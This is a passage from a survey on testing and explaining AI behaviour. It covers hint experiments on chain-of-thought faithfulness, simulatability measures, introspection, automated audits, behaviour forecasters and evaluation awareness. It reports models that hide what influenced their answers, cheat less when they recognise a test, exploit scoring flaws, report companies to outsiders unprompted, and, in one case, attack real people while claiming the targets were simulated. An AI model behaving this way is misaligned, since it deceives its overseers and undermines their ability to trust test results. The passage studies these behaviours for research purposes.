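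When a professor's opinion in the prompt changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same base model but lacks the reasoning training, did so 7% of the time. Reasoning models did worse with less obvious hints. In one test, a black square marked the correct answer in each example and a possibly wrong option in the real question. The three reasoning models acknowledged the square in 17% to 35% of cases. When a user replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model cited this as the reason for changing its answer.

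A minority of the unacknowledged switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. Models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time through random variation or sensitivity to wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when given a hint.

Chua and Evans suspect that reasoning models did better because of how they were trained. Developers have often trained other models using a reward model, which scores the whole response and may give a tidy argument a higher score than one that visibly defers to a professor. DeepSeek-R1's rewards depended mainly on its final answers. Chua and Evans couldn't test the real reward models, so their evidence is only indirect. They had GPT-4o score responses instead, and it scored the unfaithful ones higher.

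### What counts as mentioning the hint

How often models acknowledge a hint varies a great deal with its wording. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six types of hint, worded more explicitly, and reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Hints added to the questions changed an answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

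Young also judged the same reasoning by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
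| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| This answer is in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means little unless readers know which hint and standard were used.

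Users often see only the final answer, which usually doesn't reveal the hint's influence. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

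### Preferences a model finds for itself

Newer systems can also pick up hints from emails, notes and other material they retrieve with tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 downloadable models on 5,100 prompts. One prompt concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some versions summarised the user's political views, while others included only raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer them. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

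The researchers checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. This standard is stricter than asking whether the reasoning mentions the user's views. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool. The researchers also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any such record:

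unrecorded adoption = F × (1 − R)

Unrecorded adoption is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording that decision in their reasoning. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Depending on the model, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool.

Telling the models to state how each source had shaped their answers was not a reliable remedy. It narrowed the difference between the two routes for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models became worse at recording preferences from the user's message.

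These figures may understate how complete the reasoning was. Each topic had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. Some models may have reached that side without being swayed by the user, in which case there was no decision to side with the user for the reasoning to record.

Hint tests also cover only the causes that researchers think to plant, and they become less informative as models get better at resisting hints. Developers' assessments are mixed. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model does next, but reports that Mythos 5 often shows awareness that it is being tested and does not always put this into words.

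### Predicting other answers

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test, called counterfactual simulatability, to explanations that language models write in their own words. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

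The researchers found a subtler case in GPT-4. It answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't. The explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but a poor basis for predicting GPT-4's other answers.

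Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers, counting only questions that the explanation settles. Generality measures how varied those questions are. For example, the explanation "people don't eat meat" applies to more kinds of question than "Muslims don't eat pork".

Precision was only about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than explanations written afterwards. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make them more faithful.

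The 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues build one into the measure they use in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations have added 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

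### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model judged cases from seven datasets, deciding, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave, and explained its decisions. Five language models then predicted what the tested model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The researchers chose similar cases that differed from the original in only one or two details. They took them from the same datasets, which avoided most of the impossible inputs that LIME and SHAP can create.

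Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for a fairly small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The weakest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better ones. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

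No explanation could have scored 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same case. The researchers reran two models many times to find the highest possible NSG. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but both models scored only about 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between their scores and 100%.

Depending on the model, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the similar case wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2 gave one of these when deciding what a self-driving car should do. If the car continued straight it would kill four men, and if it swerved it would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, that principle still required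 the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the result. But Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same thing on the same dilemma. Either way, a reader of the first explanation would have had no reason to think gender could matter.

Most of the misleading explanations do not seem to have hidden a social bias. In the income dataset, they were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person had a different race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

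NSG also varied widely by subject. Across all the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

The size of the benefit also depends on who is predicting. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy overall, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Without explanations, the five predictors expected a different decision in the second case too often. They wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the decision stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%.

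### People gain confidence but little accuracy

People may benefit much less than these predictors did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may also have made people more confident, but the small gain in accuracy did little to justify the increase.

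Explanations helped participants predict GPT-4's next answer when they gave a rule that clearly applied to the next question, but misled them when they included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to expect GPT-4 to say that police officers had dangerous work.

The study also used two language models as judges. The weaker one improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so tests with model judges may greatly overstate how much an explanation helps a person.

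In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared different kinds of explanation using GPT-5-mini as a judge. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, and the judge predicted their answers to other questions about it. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others named the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, which the researchers found by altering the input, much as LIME does.

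| Explanation | Increase in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words gave the judge too little context. When another model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points.

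The large advantage for reasoning written before the answer is surprising, since neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth's other study found a clear advantage. The task may explain the difference. Reasoning about a passage often restates what the passage says, which helps predict any model's answers to other questions about it. Llama's reasoning, for instance, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by about 18, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

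### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A language model used to predict another model's outputs may hardly need an explanation to do so. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and colleagues had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that inferred people's professions from short biographies. Predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers still scored above 70% on several datasets.

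The researchers had chosen the cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would therefore have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The predictors apparently did the task themselves and often made the same mistakes as the classifier.

The predictors changed few of their predictions when explanations were added. One method explained the "dentist" label with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that label. The predictors scored the same with both methods.

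Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0" stopped the predictors from simply doing the task, but it created another shortcut. An "explanation" that revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon" scored higher than every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues allow that predictors may sometimes use explanations. Explanations helped more on difficult tasks, and the predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering. The result mainly undermines scores that have no baseline, such as the 80% for GPT-4. NSG subtracts what the predictor could do alone, so a predictor that ignored the explanations would give an NSG near zero. But a positive NSG doesn't show that the explanation contained information specific to the model, since an explanation could also help by making the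 task easier.

### Self-knowledge or good guesses

Mayne and colleagues tried to settle this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were more useful in all five families:

| Family | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with outside explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
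| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over explanations from an outside model, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can feel without observing their own behaviour. But the outside explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, so a model with no inside knowledge could supply most of what made self-explanations useful.

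Other evidence for privileged access comes from training. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of record. The first model did better, which suggests that it had access to information that wasn't in the record. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also cites work by Li and colleagues in which models needed less training data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models. But *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

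Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some of these advantages, which is that similar models behave similarly. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. In another test, models reported their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting, and a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

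*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises further doubts by re-examining tests in which models report on their internal states. In one test, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity and asked the model to predict each sentence's group. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of each sentence did at least as well as the model, so the model could have succeeded by reading the sentences, without any access to its own activity.

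In another test, researchers add a pattern for some concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's internal activity rather than to the prompt, and ask whether the model notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a success only if the model detects the concept before writing about it, because it could otherwise infer the concept from what it had written. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes succeeded. Singh and colleagues ran a version on four other models and added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported interference with their internal activity in these cases too. They may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell where it came from.

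A good guess is as useful as true self-knowledge to someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to learn something from the model that no outsider could work out from its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues' comparison can't establish that self-explanations provide such information. Their outside models all came from other families, and a model from the same family might have explained the answers just as well. The outside models also explained their own answers, without first studying how the other model behaved in hundreds of similar cases.

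## Testing and forecasting behaviour at scale

Even a faithful explanation of one answer reveals little about how a model responds to a million other users. To find that out, someone has to decide what to look for, collect many examples of the model's behaviour and work out what they have in common. Biologists have long done this with animals, whose brains are also hard to read.

### Studying machines as biologists study animals

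Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, argued that computer science alone could not provide an understanding of how AI systems behave in the world. Its 23 authors wanted a research programme that drew on the other sciences too. They organised it around four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. These apply to a songbird and to the bank's loan model as follows:

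| Question | Songbird | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What sets off the song, and how does the bird produce it? | Which details on the form lower the score, and how does the network compute it? |
| Development | How did this bird come to sing this song? | Which training data and methods led the model to score people this way? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird survive or breed? | What does the model do for the bank that makes the bank keep it? |
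| Evolution | How did the song change over the bird's ancestry? | Which earlier models or code did this one inherit the behaviour from? |

Someone with only black-box access can answer half of the question about mechanism by finding which inputs trigger a behaviour. Development is harder to study from outside, because doing so requires training records or a chance to test successive versions of the model.

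*Concept 1*, a page from Rahwan's research centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, acknowledges that the comparison with animals is loose. For one thing, a biologist's findings about a species usually hold for many generations, whereas findings about a model may no longer hold after its next update.

### From a trait to a test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot makes things up. This is too vague to test, so she restates it as something she can observe: when asked about a person who doesn't exist, the chatbot writes a biography instead of replying that it has no information. She writes many prompts that vary the invented person's name, profession and nationality. She also includes real people, because otherwise a chatbot that replied that it had no information about anyone would get a perfect score.

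Next she runs the prompts, some or all of them repeatedly, since the chatbot may invent a biography on one run and not on the next. She has to divide her budget between new prompts and repeat runs. With m prompts and n runs of each, the variance of her estimate of the overall rate is

B/m + W/(m × n)

B is how much the rate varies from one prompt to another, and W is how much the result varies between runs of the same prompt. Repeat runs reduce only the second part. If the chatbot invents a biography half the time overall, and its rate on a given prompt typically differs from that by 30 percentage points, she could spend 1,000 runs in these ways:

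| Prompts | Runs of each | Typical error in the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

Running each prompt once gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't distinguish a chatbot that always invents biographies for half the names from one that does so half the time for every name. A tester would need to repeat each prompt to tell them apart. If the chatbot always invents biographies for the same names, something about those names must trigger the behaviour, and she could look for it.

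She then has to score the responses. If she uses a language model as the judge, she should check a sample by hand, because a different scoring standard can change the result completely, as it did for Young's hint about a professor's opinion. Finally, she rewords the prompts. If the chatbot invents a biography in 50% of runs when she asks "Who was she?" but in only 5% when she adds "if you know", she should report a tendency to make things up that depends on how people ask, rather than a general one.

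### CheckList

Software engineers routinely test programs by giving them inputs and checking the outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted this practice to programs that process language. Developers at the time mostly measured accuracy on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. A program can do well on these examples by relying on quirks of the collection, as the classifier did with the word "Posting".

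Their system, CheckList, has three kinds of test. For a program that rates customers' comments as positive, neutral or negative, they work like this:

| Test | Example | The program passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple sentence such as "I didn't love the food" | It gives the obvious rating |
| Invariance | Replace "Chicago" with "Dallas" | The rating stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Add "I hated it" to a comment | The rating doesn't become more positive |

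CheckList generates hundreds of test sentences by filling in the blanks in templates that a tester writes. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on commercial sentiment-analysis programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences in which a customer expected something to be bad and then said that it wasn't. Replacing one place name with another changed the rating in roughly 7% to 21% of cases, depending on the program. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

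Those percentages come from sentences made from templates, so they don't measure how often the programs misread real customers. Language models have also improved greatly since 2020, but researchers still use the same kinds of test. For instance, the hint experiments on reasoning models are invariance tests, since a professor's opinion should not change a model's answer about which culture lived on maize and squash.

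### Psychology experiments on language models

Many of psychologists' existing behavioural tests consist entirely of text, so language models can take them too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on tests of how well someone works out what others think and want. The models took the tests repeatedly.

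GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. But it did badly on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Typically, a visitor criticises some curtains without knowing that her host has just bought them. Llama 2 did better than people on these stories. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that GPT-4 had trouble with this kind of social understanding and that Llama 2 was very good at it.

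Further tests contradicted both conclusions. GPT-4 had usually given no definite answer about whether the speaker knew about the curtains, because the story didn't state it. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't, GPT-4 did well. Llama 2's advantage disappeared when they varied the stories to change how likely the speaker was to have known. It may have tended to answer that people don't know things. The original scores therefore reflected more than any social understanding the models had.

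A test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists trust a personality questionnaire because people's answers are consistent with one another and correlate with their other behaviour. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, and that their answers didn't separate into the five personality factors found in people. A model that agrees with nearly everything will still get a personality profile from such a questionnaire, but the profile means little.

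Another problem is that a model's training data may already include the test, because famous experiments appear all over the internet. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 handled many classic problems about as well as people, but small changes to the problems could make its answers badly wrong.

Newer models may not make these mistakes, but researchers still have to establish what a model's score means. They can do this by testing whether the score predicts behaviour. For example, if a questionnaire rates one model as more agreeable than another, the first should give in more often when a user wrongly insists that it has made a mistake. If it doesn't, the questionnaire has not measured agreeableness in any useful sense.

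### Letting one model audit another

A fixed set of questions can only find problems that its writers thought to test for. Automated audits go further by having a language model make up the situations as it goes along. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a sentence or two describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use, and steers the conversation over many turns. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. Afterward, a judge model reads the whole conversation and scores it.

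Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 of these descriptions, and scored each conversation on 36 features, such as deception. In some conversations, the target model played an assistant at a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. This suggests the models were responding partly to a story that resembled a scandal, not only to the harm involved.

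Anthropic now relies on larger audits to assess its models. According to *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the audit of that model involved 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. In some, the model had real computer tools in an isolated environment, instead of results made up by the auditor. *Overview*, from the same summary, reports that the audit used about 30 measures and that the model improved on its predecessors on nearly all of those concerned with safety. Most of the remaining harmful behaviour involved sexual content, fake grassroots political campaigns or questions about making illegal drugs, and it appeared only after extensive attempts to provoke it.

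An audit like this is good at finding what a model can be pushed into doing, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the behaviour. It also covers many scenarios with an average of only two sessions each, so a behaviour that occurs in one session in 20 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in any given scenario. Because the auditor adapts to each reply, two models given the same scenario may have very different conversations, which makes their scores harder to compare.

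### Forecasting without explaining

Audits and test suites describe a model's general tendencies. A person who has just received an answer may want to know something more specific, such as whether the model would give the same answer again and which parts of the problem the answer depended on. Rerunning the model many times would answer both questions, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words on each run. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained models called Behavior Forecasters to predict the results of these reruns from the problem, written reasoning and answer of a single run.

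To get the correct results for training, they ran the target model 10 times on each problem. If c of n usable runs gave a certain answer, the chance of getting it again is estimated as

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

An answer that appeared in eight of ten runs therefore scores 7/9, or 0.78. To find out which parts mattered, they removed one piece of the problem at a time, such as a statement or a paragraph of evidence, and ran the model another 10 times on each altered version. The importance of a piece is

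(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

where p₀ is how often the model gave the answer to the full problem and p₁ is how often it did so without that piece. If removing a statement reduces the rate from 90% to 30%, the statement scores 0.67. (Negative results count as zero.) This part of the study used only problems on which the model gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, so that random variation would not be mistaken for an effect.

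The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose training data is public. The problems were logic puzzles, mathematical word problems and factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia. The second target, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, did only the puzzles and the factual claims. Each forecaster began as a copy of its target, with a new output layer that produces numbers instead of text.

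Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same records and made their own estimates. The scores below measure how well each system ranked the cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance:

| Forecast | Behavior Forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: which parts mattered | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo: whether the answer would recur | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
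| Qwen: which parts mattered | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen: whether the answer would recur | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The forecasters outperformed the larger models in every comparison and used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power per forecast. That figure excludes the computing power used to make the training data. The test problems averaged 58 removable pieces, so finding which pieces mattered took nearly 600 runs per problem. A forecaster is therefore worth building only for someone who needs a great many forecasts about the same model.

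The forecaster's advantage over Claude also varied. On OLMo, it led by only 0.041 in identifying which parts mattered (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.068). Its larger lead in predicting whether answers would recur came mostly from the logic puzzles, where it scored 0.627 against Claude's 0.069. Claude did slightly better on the factual claims (0.607 against 0.580), and even the forecaster scored only 0.140 on the mathematical problems.

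Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains more information about a model's future behaviour than an ordinary reading reveals. Their evidence supports this for one of the two forecasts. Without the reasoning, the score for predicting whether an answer would recur fell from 0.568 to 0.316, but the score for identifying which parts mattered hardly changed (0.723 to 0.714). Nearly all the information useful for the second forecast therefore came from the problem and the answer.

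The forecasters also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of examples with the correct results. The larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude, had no such training and might have done better with it. OLMo did worse still when it read its own records, scoring at most 0.226 for which parts mattered and 0.159 for whether the answer would recur, so having produced the reasoning evidently did not help it much.

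Building a forecaster this way requires a copy of the target's parameters, so an outsider with black-box access could not do it. When Levy and colleagues started from random parameters, the score fell from 0.723 to 0.534 for forecasting which parts mattered and from 0.568 to 0.477 for forecasting recurrence. They did not try starting from a different trained model, which an outsider could do. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest this might work, because Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did.

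### What a forecast leaves out

A forecast like this can be useful without an explanation. Levy and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide when a system should withhold an answer or pass it to a person. If a bank used a reasoning model to assess loans, it could use forecasts to identify decisions that might easily have gone the other way and send them all to a member of staff. The bank wouldn't have to judge whether the model's stated reasons were faithful, and it could check the forecasts by rerunning a sample of cases.

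Forecasts can also help detect influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. Levy and colleagues adapted one forecaster to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without the hint in its prompt. On 610 records, it scored 0.800, against 0.768 for Claude and 0.668 for GPT-5.4.

But a refused applicant would learn little from a forecast that the model had a 40% chance of refusing her again. She might reasonably demand a second decision, but she wouldn't know what had counted against her. She would learn more from a forecast of which parts of her application mattered, which is a simple behavioural explanation. If her address got a high score, she would know that the decision depended on it. She wouldn't know whether a different address would have helped, because the forecaster learned only what happens when part of the input is missing.

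More seriously, a forecast doesn't extend to new kinds of case as an explanation can. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict what it will do with a photograph of a sheep on a ski slope, even if nobody has tested one. A forecaster provides no such rule. When Levy and colleagues trained one on factual claims and mathematical problems, it was useless at predicting whether answers to logic puzzles would recur, with a score of 0.005. Up to about 600 steps of further training on puzzles raised the score to 0.438. Before that, a user unaware of the problem would have seen only a number, with nothing to indicate that it was worthless. The forecaster is also an opaque system, so people have to test it on the kinds of case where they want to use it.

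### When a model recognises the test

Tests are informative only if a model behaves in them much as it does elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was in an evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and the figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved any differently.

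*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. Anthropic measured this with tools that read the models' internals, so an outsider could not repeat the measurement.

Anthropic acknowledges that this awareness affects how confident it can be in its safety findings, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the awareness may be more common than the company believes. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

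Tests can underestimate how often a model misbehaves if its behaviour depends on whether it classifies a run as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it classifies as tests and 20% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies half of its tests correctly, testers will observe a rate of 10.5%. If it classifies 96% of them correctly, they will observe less than 2%, although users would still encounter misbehaviour in 20% of the runs it classifies as real. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

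Some evidence suggests that a model can behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across a larger set of honeypots, but it still exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Its good record on honeypots may therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise them. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tried the added line on only one honeypot.

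OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

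These findings may be compatible. According to the line peralice added, the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong clue to its purpose. A model that infers the purpose correctly may behave better than usual, while one that infers the wrong purpose may behave worse, perhaps because it treats finishing the task at any cost as the goal. If so, recognising a test doesn't bias the results in a predictable direction, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use.

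Bad behaviour in a test also can't be dismissed just because the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

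Testers can measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same test with and without a line about its purpose, as peralice did, but this still compares one test with another. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests with real use is more informative, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference directly. Comparing tests with real use requires records of what a model did for its users, which are usually available only to the company that runs it.

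## How people come to trust a system they cannot see into

Most people who depend on an opaque system never test it properly. A loan officer sees some of the model's scores turn out well or badly, hears what her colleagues think of it and perhaps reads a short explanation beside each score. This shapes her attitude to the model, and her attitude affects which scores she follows.

Too much trust can be as harmful as too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people trust each other and how they trust machines. It uses "misuse" for relying on automation when one shouldn't and "disuse" for rejecting automation that works. In one case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers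 that could have helped them.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as the attitude of expecting something to help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow from that attitude. People tend to rely on machines they trust, but a pilot who trusts the autopilot may not have time to switch it on.

They group the sources of trust under three headings:

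| Basis | What it covers | For the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does, now and in the past | How many applicants with good scores repaid |
| Process | How the system works, and whether that suits the situation | Whether the model weighs income and debt sensibly |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that | Whether the bank built the model to predict repayment or to sell more loans |

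Someone dealing with an opaque system can observe its performance but has to guess at most of its process. Lee and See note that people make such inferences all the time. If the scores have been good, the officer will probably assume that the model arrives at them in a sensible way, though the old story of the network that sorted tanks by the weather shows how wrong this assumption can be. Trust with only one basis is also fragile. An officer who trusts the model only for its record may give up on it after one bad month.

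Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that trust changes about as much as the system's ability does. An officer who rates her trust in two models at 5.2 and 5.0 out of 7 has poor resolution if the first is right 95% of the time and the second 65%. Specificity means that her trust differs between tasks the system does well and tasks it does badly, and that it changes when an update makes the system worse.

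### Warranted trust

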